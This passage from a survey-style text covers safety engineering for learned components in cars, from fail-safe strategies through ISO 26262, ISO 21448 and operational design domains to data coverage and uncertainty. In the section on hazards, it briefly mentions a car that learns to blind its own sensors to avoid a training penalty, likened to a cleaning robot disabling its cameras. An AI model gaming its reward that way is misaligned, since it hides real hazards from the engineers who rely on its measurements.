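Even a perfect reject option needs somebody to take over. If a driver needs two seconds to understand the problem and brake, a car at 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed, travels almost 40 metres in that time. A system that processed ten images a second and rejected only 1% of them would hand over to the driver six times a minute. Varshney and Alemzadeh conclude that handing over to a person suits only decisions that leave enough time. When a system has only milliseconds to act, it can only stop operating "in a reasonable manner", as a train does with a dead man's switch.

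Which strategy is reasonable depends on the hazard. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, argues that no component is fail-safe in itself and that a protection function is fail-safe only with respect to a particular hazard. Shutting down a particle beam or a magnet can involve substantial physical processes.

In SMIRK, for example, the car does not brake when the second model rejects an image. This failure is safe in that it avoids ghost braking. But if a pedestrian is on the road, it is the failure the system should prevent, and only the driver can still respond.

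Teams using surgical robots have more time and better fallbacks, since they can restart the robot, finish the operation by hand or postpone it. Varshney and Alemzadeh report that incidents still occur, often from a combination of causes such as a faulty instrument, the surgeon's actions and the patient's medical history.

### Procedural safeguards

Procedural safeguards are measures outside a system's core functions, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Hansson also considers maintenance and incident reporting important. For machine learning, Varshney proposes well-designed software tools that guide developers and warn them of mistakes, because people without much expertise can easily choose unsuitable training data or set up a misleading test.

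He also proposes openness, with developers publishing their code so that outsiders can look for hazards in it. For a learned component, they should publish the data too. Nobody could tell from SMIRK's code alone, for example, that its catalogue of human figures contains no girls. Companies have a reason to refuse, since their data may be the most valuable thing they own.

Varshney and Alemzadeh count simulated emergencies as another procedural safeguard. Before a surgical robot operates on anyone, its developers can feed it noisy sensor readings or a novice's wrong commands in a virtual operating room and check whether it still makes safe decisions. The results also show where the robot needs a way to fail safely.

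For cars, Mohseni and colleagues (2019) suggest displaying the model's uncertainty to the driver. This works only if the driver is watching, and warnings in a manual don't help pedestrians. A driverless car has nobody on board to warn, so its procedural safeguards have to work through the people who develop, inspect and maintain it.

### Where research has concentrated

Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers, published between January 2015 and September 2020, on techniques that could help certify learned components, mainly in transport. Robustness and verification were by far the most popular topics. Their appendix lists about 45 papers on robustness and 75 on verification, which covers mathematical proof and systematic testing, compared with 15 on out-of-distribution detection, 12 on methods of explaining models, and only two on interpretable models.

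Whether researchers have neglected inherently safe design therefore depends on how it is defined. Under Varshney's definition they have, since interpretable models account for less than 1% of the papers. Mohseni and colleagues also count verification as inherently safe design, reasoning that a model proved free of errors would be intrinsically safe. Under their definition, it is the most studied strategy. But the proofs available when they wrote covered only small networks or narrow properties, such as whether a slight change in brightness alters the output, so they did not remove the hazard of a missed pedestrian.

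The taxonomy covers about 300 papers, but Mohseni and colleagues deliberately balanced the topics, so the number of papers on each topic gives little indication of where research has concentrated. The three strategies in the taxonomy are inherently safe design, better performance and robustness, and error detection during operation. The second roughly replaces safety reserves, and the third replaces safe fail. Mohseni and colleagues mention procedural safeguards, in the form of interfaces that keep users from trusting a product too much, but don't include them in the table of techniques. They recommend combining strategies because none guarantees a model without errors.

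Tambon and colleagues did not look for procedural safeguards either, only for methods that work on the algorithm or the structure of the system, so the absence of audits and training from their review does not mean that nobody studied them. There is a clearer gap in practical use. Only about a fifth of the data sets in the papers they reviewed came from driving or aviation, and many of the others were standard collections of small images, such as handwritten digits. Just 14 papers proposed a way to certify a whole system, with hardly any detailed case studies.

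*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) widens the scheme by collecting strategies that do not require calculating probabilities and applying them to systems built on large language models. Two of the four strategies reappear, as overdesign, which makes a system stronger than strictly necessary, and fail-safe design. The paper also includes compartmentalisation, which divides a system so that damage in one part does not spread. Varshney's machine learning versions of the four strategies include nothing similar, because they mostly concern a single model and the people around it.

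*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on research into disasters to argue that the best defence is inherently safe design, in which a system has no points of hazard and so needs less risk control. It finds that AI research pays too little attention to this approach. The hazards it discusses include organisational practices as well as technical faults, so a more interpretable model would address only part of the criticism.

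### The order of measures in ISO 12100

Varshney presents the four strategies without ranking them. Machine builders do have a ranking, in ISO 12100. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021), in *AI at work*, describe it as the only type A machinery standard, meaning one whose general principles apply to many kinds of machine. It sets out three steps:

1. Inherently safe design avoids a hazard or limits the harm it can do, for example with rounded edges or a weaker motor.
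2. Technical protection guards against the hazards that remain, for example with a light barrier that switches the machine off when someone reaches in.
3. User information explains the intended use and the residual risk, for example on warning signs.

Anyone who follows the standard must take the steps in order. As Adler and Klaes explain, a builder should remove a hazard rather than guard against it, and guard against it rather than warn about it. The standard has no separate step for safety reserves, and its user information step is much narrower than procedural safeguards, which also include audits. The later steps are still not optional, a lesson Hansson draws from the Titanic, whose watertight compartments did not justify having too few lifeboats.

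ISO 12100 applies inherently safe design to the machine, while Varshney applies it to the model. A delivery robot that is too light and slow to injure anyone is inherently safe under ISO 12100, even if no one can interpret its neural network. For physical systems, making the machine itself safe is often more promising because it does not depend on the network being right.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) uses a different four-part scheme: inherent, passive, active and procedural measures. A fence around a robot is passive because it protects people without having to detect them. A light barrier is active because it does have to detect them. The reject option is also active, so it can fail by not detecting a problem.

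Adler and Klaes doubt that the three steps are enough for autonomous machines. A robot arm that works beside people is safer if its gripper can never move fast or press hard, but it gets less done. The builder could instead slow the arm only when someone is near. Similarly, a mobile robot could steer around a person instead of making an emergency stop, but it would have to predict where the person is going and allow for anyone hidden from its sensors. In an open yard, it may also meet cyclists or other moving objects that its designers never considered.

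A light barrier cannot do any of this, so the builder will probably use a neural network. The protection in the second step is then a learned component, and the builder has to show that it is dependable. ISO 12100 refers the builder to IEC 61508 for questions about software.

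## Why existing software safety standards do not fit learned components

IEC 61508 assumes that somebody writes a program. The most detailed studies of how learned components fit such a standard are of ISO 26262, its version for cars. Salay and colleagues searched all ten parts of the first edition and found five places where a learned component would need different treatment from a programmed one, all in the parts on hazard analysis and software development.

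### Hazards and the absent driver

ISO 26262 counts something as a hazard only if a malfunction causes it. But a complacent driver who stops watching the road is in danger even when everything works. The standard already requires manufacturers to address foreseeable misuse, but drivers who seldom steer also lose skill and respond less well in an emergency, without misusing anything. Salay and colleagues considered misuse too simple a description of the problem and recommended a wider definition of a hazard that includes harm from the way people and automation affect each other. ISO 21448 now covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

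Learning can also create its own hazards. A car penalized in training for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer detect how close it is, much like the cleaning robot that disables its cameras. Salay and colleagues thought the standard could handle such cases because engineers can trace them to a fault in the reward.

The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 works even less well for a vehicle with no driver, because its controllability rating depends on "the timely reactions of the driver". Engineers who applied the rating literally to a driverless truck would have to rate almost every hazard as uncontrollable. The rating would then no longer distinguish a truck that can pull over by itself from one that can only stop in a fast lane.

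*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., June 2026) proposes two ratings to fill the gap. Three of its six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Transferability, rated from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no workable fallback), is how reliably the vehicle can switch to a fallback and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. Predictability, rated from P0 (best) to P3, is how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do. To grade predictability, engineers would check whether the vehicle's motion fits the situation, whether its intention becomes clear before others have to react, whether its signals match its movements, and whether it brakes or drifts for no visible reason. The worst result sets the grade.

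The two ratings combine into a controllability class from 0 (best) to 3:

$$C_u=\min(3,\;T+\Delta_P)$$

The penalty Δ<sub>P</sub> is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A truck that reliably pulls onto the hard shoulder (T1) scores 2 if cyclists often misjudge what it will do next (P2). If the shoulder is blocked and the truck can only stop in its lane (T2), it scores 3. Shinde and colleagues want engineers to record such gaps between the fallback they designed and the one the vehicle can achieve in real conditions.

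They report no trial on a vehicle and offer the formula only as an illustration that would need calibrating against data on hazardous events. They also warn that a company cannot train its software to score well on predictability and then present the same score as independent evidence. The new class would not replace the official controllability rating or relax the integrity level. It would give engineers better evidence, but they would still have to decide what the official rating means when there is no driver.

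### New faults, familiar failures

ISO 26262 requires engineers to analyse how faults lead to failures. Some faults exist only in learned components, such as errors in the training set, the learning algorithm or the structure of the network. If a neuron randomly changes its connections during operation, however, that is an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network.

All of these faults cause a wrong output for some input. Most programs fail this way too, so Salay and colleagues concluded that the standard's failure analysis still works. They recommended only that the standard also require tools suited to the new faults, such as a method that traces misclassified images back to bad training data.

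### Why nobody can fully specify "pedestrian"

The V-model assumes complete specifications, which let engineers verify each step against the previous one and trace the finished software back to the hazards. Aircraft software standards make the same assumption. A training set cannot replace a specification that covers every possible input, because it contains only a limited number of examples. Training does not verify the network either, because it fits the network to those examples, and their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the network is correct.

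Parts of the V-model still apply to learned components. "Identify pedestrians" is a complete top-level requirement, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. They can also specify which data to collect and check the collected data against that specification. Testers of conventional software cannot try every input either, so they measure how much their tests cover.

The detector's behaviour is harder. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, a 2012 paper by engineers from the inspection company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch, argued that functions that depend on perceiving the surroundings may be impossible to specify completely. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, worked through what this means for a pedestrian detector. Let I be an image and F(I) the correct answer to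 whether it shows a pedestrian. A sufficient condition guarantees a "yes", and a necessary condition holds whenever the answer is "yes":

$$I\models C_{suf}\Rightarrow F(I)=\text{yes}\qquad\qquad F(I)=\text{yes}\Rightarrow I\models C_{nec}$$

A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, so this description is a sufficient condition for being one. But it leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is hidden. Being less than eight feet tall is a necessary condition (the 2017 paper used nine), but a postbox also meets it. A complete specification of a pedestrian would need a condition that is both sufficient and necessary.

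Adding detail to the description of a pedestrian does not help much, because of what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The description relies on legs, arms, torsos and heads, which software also has to find in the pixels and which are no easier to define. Engineers can instead use a wire-frame model of the body, which software can fit to an image and a person can inspect. But they still have to train the model partly on examples.

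The argument against a complete specification rests on psychological evidence about human categories and on the lack of any working definition. This does not prove that a complete specification is impossible, but in practice a manufacturer still has none to work from. The lack of a definition also counts in favour of machine learning, since a programmer would need one too. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that the standard relax its demand for a complete specification where a function depends on perception, rather than forbid learned components there.

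### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki first ask whether learning is necessary, and propose requiring developers to write a program if they can specify the function completely. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified completely, because suitable sensors and signal processing can detect obstacles without identifying them. If the car only has to avoid whatever is in front of it, detecting obstacles protects pedestrians too. If it cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it must identify which one is a person. Even in ordinary driving, a car that brakes for every obstacle may brake for a plastic bag, and SMIRK's developers judged that unnecessary braking could be fatal.

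Where learning is necessary, developers would write two documents in place of the complete specification. One sets requirements for the data. The other is the strongest partial specification they can manage, meaning a set of rules that every input and output must obey. It can include the sufficient and necessary conditions above and facts about context, such as that a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin. It can also include invariants, which are changes to the input that must not change the answer:

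$$F(g(I))=F(I)$$

If *g* adds snow to an image, the detector must give the same answer as before. This rule could have exposed the weakness of the detector trained without snowy images, but only if someone had thought to consider snow. Developers can use such rules to generate training images, constrain training, check the finished network and monitor its outputs on the road.

Unlike a test set, a partial specification applies to an unlimited number of images. However, a detector can obey many rules and still be useless. For example, a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies both the height rule and the snow rule. Developers therefore still need test data to measure how many pedestrians the detector misses.

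### Techniques written for code

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists 75 development techniques. Of these, 34 apply to units, the individual components of a program, and the rest apply to the architecture that connects them. Salay and colleagues assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units, and sorted the 34 unit techniques by whether they apply directly to learned components, need adapting, or do not apply.

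| Technique | What it involves for a program | For a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary value analysis | Testing inputs at the edges of the permitted range | Applies directly, since testers need not see inside |
| Fault injection | Introducing faults on purpose to see what happens | Applies directly, by breaking links or changing parameters |
| Walk-through | Going through the code by hand | Needs adapting, since nobody can read the parameters |
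| No multiple use of variable names | Giving each variable its own name | Does not apply, since there are no such variables |

Roughly 14 of the 34 techniques (about 40%) did not apply, and the share was similar among the highly recommended ones. Many highly recommended techniques did apply directly, but mostly at the lower integrity levels, so the fit was worse at the higher levels, where the risk is greatest.

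The 40% somewhat overstates the loss of safety, because a rule about variable names prevents a mistake that cannot occur in a network. But the rule is also meant to help people understand the software and find errors in it. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard state this purpose and require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques for whatever technology is used. That would also help developers who use functional programming, a mature style that the existing rules do not suit. But someone has to supply those techniques, and a year later Salay and Czarnecki found no generally accepted design principles for learned components that could replace the coding rules.

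They also measured the two main obstacles separately. They added eight coding guidelines to their list, bringing it to 83 methods, and calculated what share of the verification and testing methods would remain if a component had no specification, or if people could not interpret it. Verification here means checking a design by inspection, analysis or proof, and testing means running the component. They counted a highly recommended method twice as much as a recommended one and averaged the results over the four integrity levels.

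| Component | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret it | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but people cannot interpret it | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, so developers can use at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods on it unless they adapt the methods or write a partial specification.

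Salay and Czarnecki went through Part 6 requirement by requirement and proposed changes. Developers would have to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, or justify another choice in the safety case. They would have to show that every input feature is causally related to the answer, which rules out using an image's average brightness to detect pedestrians, even if it predicts them well. They could measure the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, just as they measure the share of a program's statements that the tests execute under the existing standard. They would also have to find out why the component passed or failed each test, since a detector can be right for the wrong reason. That depends on methods for explaining networks, which were still being researched.

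The standard requires developers to treat every failed software test as serious, at every integrity level, because a programmer can remove any error on a known input. This requirement fits learned components especially poorly, since they nearly always fail some of their tests. Salay and Czarnecki propose setting a maximum error rate based on the safety requirements and their integrity level, and using the architecture to handle the remaining errors. The standard sets no error rates for software, so this would be a considerable change.

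### One network for the whole drive

ISO 26262 calls for an architecture of small units, each with a clear purpose. An end-to-end system turns sensor data directly into driving commands, so it has no separate unit for finding lanes or planning a path. Researchers may find parts of the trained network that play similar roles, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. In some cases, an end-to-end system also needs exponentially more training data than a designed architecture. In 2017, Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard allow learning only within individual components, and the adapted requirements of 2018 leave out end-to-end systems.

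Much of the industry has instead moved towards end-to-end learning. *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the approach as an obscure experiment a decade ago that many developers now use at least in part. Tesla switched to it a few years ago. The London company Wayve uses it in supervised rides offered through Uber, and Mercedes-Benz plans to build Wayve's system into cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). The Dutch vehicle regulator approved Tesla's hands-free system in April 2026 on condition that drivers stay attentive and fully responsible (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*). EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December (European Transport Safety Council, 2026, *Q&A*).

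Developers of self-driving cars disagree about whether end-to-end learning is enough for safety. Waymo combines it with programmed rules and maps, and told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Wayve replies that programmed safety rules become brittle in unforeseen situations. Both companies are defending their own products. Nissan, a Wayve customer, is still assessing the system, and its technology chief finds it difficult to see how the system makes decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, would not call either approach safer.

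The reason for the 2017 advice still applies. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that the public evidence for end-to-end driving systems still consists mainly of benchmark results rather than guarantees. Researchers are looking for substitutes for the missing units. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, divides the safety argument, rather than the software, into parts. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) tries to prove limits on the behaviour of a steering network, which turns camera images into driving commands, in conditions nobody has driven in.

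*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate modules are still the predominant design. With fixed interfaces, engineers can check each module separately and replace one without checking the whole system again. But this is becoming harder even in modular systems, because what a car should do depends on what it expects other road users to do, which depends on the car's own plans. Every value that one module passes to another can be within its permitted range while the modules together produce bad driving.

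The standard has changed slowly. The German standards body DIN, on its project page *Road vehicles*, dates the current version of Part 6 to December 2018 and lists the next as a working draft. The safety company UL (2024) expected the new edition to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and to appear in 2027. By July 2026 the consultancy Omnex (2026) put publication in the second quarter of 2028. According to ISO, the draft of Part 7, on production, exempts systems already under development when it is published, so it would not cover cars that companies are designing now. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, has addressed AI in road vehicles since 2024.

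### How much of the problem comes from learning?

Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", meaning the V-model of software development. Nolte and colleagues reply that machine learning is not the only cause. A car on public roads operates in an open world, where its developers cannot foresee every situation, whether they write rules or collect training data.

Nolte and colleagues therefore recommend analysing the car's behaviour before asking how the software works. In their hypothetical example of the pedestrian between parked cars, engineers first require the car to respond to hidden pedestrians, whatever software it uses. They then consider what could cause it to fail, such as a broken part, a weak sensor, a poorly trained model or a gap in the specification. If the car uses a learned component, they also require the training data to contain labelled areas where people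 could be hidden. Nolte and colleagues call their approach a starting point.

Their reply applies to much of the 2017 analysis. Drivers would also grow complacent in a car that conventional software drove well, and a driverless car would need a new controllability rating whatever software it used. Defining "pedestrian" is no easier for a programmer than for someone collecting training images. A committee could fix the rules about variable names by redrafting them.

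Salay and Czarnecki's impact scores suggest that 97% of the testing methods would be usable again if the open world were no obstacle and a complete specification existed. Only 26% of the verification methods would be, because people still could not interpret the network. Nolte and colleagues agree that this problem is specific to AI. They add that a slight change in the input can greatly change a network's output, and that engineers have to justify the labels, balance and coverage of the training data. Errors on known test inputs and unpredictable changes after retraining are also specific to AI, since a programmer can correct a single error in conventional code without changing the rest.

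Engineers also have to connect a component's error rate to the safety of the whole car, as SMIRK's developers did when they allowed the detector to miss 7% of pedestrians. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers are still looking for good measures of safety for the whole car, and that this difficulty does not depend on how the software works. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already set requirements for the whole system, but provides no specific method for connecting them to the AI component. An end-to-end system may not have a separate pedestrian detector to which engineers could apply a limit like SMIRK's.

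## Describing the operating conditions and the training data

Engineers can describe the conditions in which a detector has to find pedestrians and require data that cover those conditions, even though nobody can define "pedestrian" completely. To do this well, they need to know which conditions are dangerous. ISO 21448 sets out how to look for dangerous conditions for road vehicles.

### Hazards without a malfunction

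ISO 26262 assumes that a car is safe if it works as its designers intended. ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers the functional insufficiencies that make this assumption fail. ISO (2022) divides them into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. ISO considers these insufficiencies especially relevant to machine learning.

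An insufficiency causes a problem only when a triggering condition activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a car. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), when a detector misses an object, the triggering condition includes the object itself and anything that made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

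*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that involves both a performance insufficiency and an insufficiency of specification. An automated car follows a truck that has sheets of ice on it. The car's sensors detect the truck's load poorly, so the car keeps the same distance, which is hazardous here although it is not unusual behaviour. If the ice then falls, the car makes an evasive manoeuvre that its designers specified badly. The ice on the truck triggers the performance insufficiency, and the falling ice triggers the insufficiency of specification.

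### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The examples here are for a hypothetical pedestrian detector.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: it finds people in clear weather | Area 2: tests have shown that it misses people in snow |
| Unknown | Area 4: it would find people carrying ladders, but nobody has checked | Area 3: it would miss people under umbrellas, but nobody has checked |

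The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. Borg and colleagues describe the process as a loop, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers describe the function, identify its hazards and accept those whose risk is already reasonable.
2. For the other hazards, they look for triggering conditions and judge whether the car would respond acceptably.
3. If it would not, they improve the system, restrict its use or have it hand control to the driver.
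4. They test the car in the known hazardous scenarios.
5. They search for unknown ones, for example by varying scenarios at random. Any hazardous scenario they find moves from area 3 to area 2, and they return to step 3.

The search continues after release, when manufacturers monitor events such as drivers unexpectedly taking over.

The method runs into difficulty in Area 3 because nobody can count the scenarios in it. An engineer who finds 50 new hazardous scenarios in a month cannot tell whether another 50 or another 50,000 remain. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 has no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk instead.

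Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how severe the harm is. The manufacturer therefore sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate based on traffic statistics, and uses statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough.

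The manufacturer also has to know how often dangerous conditions coincide. Suppose that 1% of driving is past children crossing the road and 2% is into a low sun. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.02% of driving. But children walk to school in the morning, when the sun is often low. If a tenth of the driving past them is into a low sun, the two coincide in 0.1% of driving, five times as much. ISO 21448 requires engineers to take such dependence into account. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work for Mercedes-Benz, argue that only customers' cars can supply sufficiently representative data. They were developing a way to condense recorded drives into statistics, but had not yet settled how to represent the correlations.

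Putze and colleagues found a more basic problem in ISO 21448. The standard defines a hazard by referring to "hazardous behaviour", which it never defines. Defining that behaviour by its causes would be circular, because the definition of a functional insufficiency also refers to hazardous behaviour. They propose defining a hazard as any potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Without these definitions, two companies could disagree about whether following the icy truck too closely counts towards the acceptance criterion when no ice falls.

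### Writing down an operational design domain

Engineers can also shrink area 3 by limiting where and when the car drives. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes defining the operational design domain as the first step and searching for triggering conditions as the next.

In ISO 34503, ISO (2023) provides a hierarchy of attributes for describing such a domain, mainly for vehicles that drive themselves without constant supervision. Some attributes are static, such as road types and junctions. Others change, such as weather, light and the other road users present. A description for an imaginary driverless shuttle might include these entries:

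| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded | How the shuttle could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped streets in one town | Level crossings | Satellite position and map |
| Speed | Up to 30 km/h | Anything faster | Wheel sensors |
| Sun | At least 10° above the horizon | Low sun and night | Clock and position |
| Rain and snow | Rain up to 5 mm an hour | Heavier rain, any snow | Rain sensor, thermometer and camera |
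| Road users | Pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles | Horses | Camera and a learned component |

The numbers make the description testable, because without them testers could not agree on what "light rain" covers. The description's writers must also decide whether the shuttle may drive in conditions they did not mention, such as on a flooded road.

Detecting a breach of the operating conditions is often harder than defining one. The shuttle can calculate the sun's height from the time and its own position, but it probably needs a learned component to recognise a horse. It would then rely on a learned component to detect when its learned components are outside those conditions.

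In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyse a mistake of this kind. A car allows hands-off driving only under certain conditions, such as on divided highways with clear lane markings. If its perception software wrongly detects these conditions, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car still needs manual steering. Under ISO 26262, they rated this hazard QM, the level that requires no special safety work, because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448, however, required an assessment of the hazard's residual risk. They assumed that this risk was too high and added a requirement that the car confirm its location in several different ways.

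Once a vehicle has left its domain, the driver or the system has to respond. A driverless shuttle would have to reach what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping at the side of the road.

### Requirements on data

Each row of the shuttle's description leads to requirements on the data, including relevance and completeness. Images of motorways would make a test set larger but provide little relevant evidence of how the detector performs in a town. Completeness means covering every permitted condition up to its limit, including rain of 5 mm an hour. It also makes sense to include conditions slightly beyond the limit, since the shuttle may need time to detect that it has crossed it.

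Wheelchair users may be so rare in a random sample of street images that a detector learns little about them. Developers can balance the training data by collecting more images of them, but the data then no longer reflect how often wheelchair users appear on the street. For testing, developers can measure the miss rate for each group separately and weight each rate by how often the shuttle encounters that group.

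Inaccurate labels can hide a detector's errors. Suppose a detector misses 100 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set, or 10%. If 40 of those 100 were hard to see and the annotators missed them too, the measured miss rate is 60 out of 960 labelled pedestrians, or 6.25%, and the detector passes SMIRK's limit of 7%.

ISO/PAS 8800 lists dataset properties such as accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) turns them into requirements that testers can check. One example requires at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all fully annotated, so a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails. Another requires that no more than 70% of an annotated pedestrian be hidden.

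These checks are clear, but passing them proves little about safety. Ten thousand annotated images from one sunny afternoon would satisfy the first requirement. The second could exclude people almost entirely hidden behind parked cars, even though a car needs to notice them early. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues therefore recommend analysing the data set itself for hazards, using guidewords like those analysts apply to a car's functions. With the guideword "no", for instance, engineers might notice that the set contains no pedestrians at night. Experts also list errors they have seen before, such as a system mistaking shadows for obstacles, and developers can then create artificial scenes to test for them.

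Independence means that information must not leak between training and test data, as it does when consecutive frames of one video end up in both. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues describe an experiment with nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public data sets that researchers use to train systems that map roads from sensor data. In both, the training and test data often cover the same places. When the experimenters split the data so that training and testing covered different places, performance dropped significantly, so part of the original score had come from familiarity with the locations. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues also judge that nuScenes and two other driving data sets, KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, only partly address completeness and representativeness.

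### The arithmetic of coverage

Covering each condition separately is fairly easy, but covering every combination soon becomes impossible. If a description has ten attributes with five possible values each, there are

$$5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$$

combinations. An eleventh attribute raises the total to almost 49 million. Some combinations cannot occur, such as heavy snow at 30°C, but a single image would not be enough for the rest. With 100 images for each of the original combinations, the data set would need nearly a billion.

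Pairwise coverage is a partial remedy that requires the data to contain every pair of values, such as a child with rain, but not every full combination. Ten attributes with five values each give 1,125 pairs of values (45 pairs of attributes times 25 pairs of values each). One scene contains 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover them all.

Pairwise coverage works well when one or two conditions are enough to cause a failure. A detector may fail only when three occur together, such as a child, a dark coat and darkness. A data set could show a child in a dark coat by day, a child in a light coat at night and an adult in a dark coat at night. It would contain all three pairs without showing a child in a dark coat at night. Ten attributes have 15,000 triples of values, and 40 scenes can cover at most 4,800 of them. Pairwise coverage also counts a pair as covered after one image,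 although a detector that finds one child in the rain may miss the next. It also cannot reveal an attribute that nobody listed.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, take account of how often combinations occur. They use a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation, which estimates the probability that the next case will have a combination absent from the data:

$$\text{probability of a new combination}\approx\frac{f_1}{n}$$

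Here *n* is the number of samples and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of combinations that appear exactly once. If 2,000 of 10,000 recorded situations each have a combination that no other recording shares, the next situation has about a 20% chance of having an unrecorded combination. This estimate partly solves the problem of area 3, because it gives the probability of unseen combinations without counting them. But it assumes that samples are independent, which consecutive video frames are not, and it considers only the recorded attributes.

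Blind-spot mass extends the idea to combinations with too few samples. Pal and colleagues tested it on activity recognition from wearable motion sensors. In recordings of two people, they divided 14 activities into 78 states by sensor tilt and movement intensity. With a still finer division, they estimated that about 95% of what such a device would encounter in use fell into states with fewer than five samples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis.

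The 95% depends heavily on how finely one divides the states. It is not an error rate, because a model may do well on a rare state that resembles a common one. If the model were right 99% of the time in the well-covered states, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to almost 100%. Pal and colleagues also define a version that weights each state by the consequences of failure, which would be more useful for a car. Neither this experiment nor the one on separated locations measured harm. Ullrich and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it was still unclear how biased data, distribution shift and poor data quality affect safety.

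### Burton and Herd's layers of uncertainty

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) trace how these gaps weaken a safety case. Uncertainty starts in the environment, which is too complex and changeable to describe completely. A system observes this environment through sensors with limited range and resolution. The developers' data are a sample of those observations and may be wrongly labelled. The model trained on these data may fail on new inputs or respond differently to nearly identical ones. The safety argument is subject to all these uncertainties and to doubts about its own reasoning. Nolte and colleagues consider only the data and model layers to be specific to AI.

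They express the task as a contract. For every input *i* that meets the assumptions *A* about the operating conditions, the output of the model *M* must meet the guarantees *G*:

$$A(i)\Rightarrow G(i,M(i))$$

For the shuttle, *A* might require daylight and *G* might require the detector to report every pedestrian within 50 metres. No realistic detector always does so, which means that developers can only aim for a high enough probability, set by the acceptance criterion *AC*:

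$$P\bigl(G(i,M(i))\mid A(i)\bigr)\geq AC$$

This probability depends on how often each input occurs in the operational design domain, which nobody knows exactly, so developers measure the failure rate on a sample, often as if all inputs were equally likely. If half the test images show dry streets and half show rain, and the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in the dry and 12% in rain, its measured miss rate is 7%. The actual rate is 4% in a town where a fifth of encounters with pedestrians happen in rain, and 10% in a town where four fifths do. Burton and Herd call the difference between the measured and the actual rate an assurance gap.

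More testing closes only part of this gap. Burton and Herd use a scale that separates chance and statistical error from doubts about whether the evidence is valid, and from ignorance of how the world works. A million more test images would make the measured rate more precise, but would not show that the images represent the town or that the developers have thought of every kind of pedestrian. The same ignorance weakens runtime checks for unfamiliar inputs, because engineers must define which inputs are familiar before they can define "unfamiliar".

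Burton and Herd suggest three measures for a pedestrian recogniser: requiring it to detect all obstacles, human or not; restricting the environment further; and collecting more evidence during operation. That evidence can widen or narrow the operational design domain. After a year of good results in light rain, the shuttle's developers might permit it to run in heavier rain once they had repeated the safety assessment. If they discovered that the shuttle overlooked people under umbrellas, they might have to keep it out of the rain altogether.

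## Architectures that limit what a learned component can do

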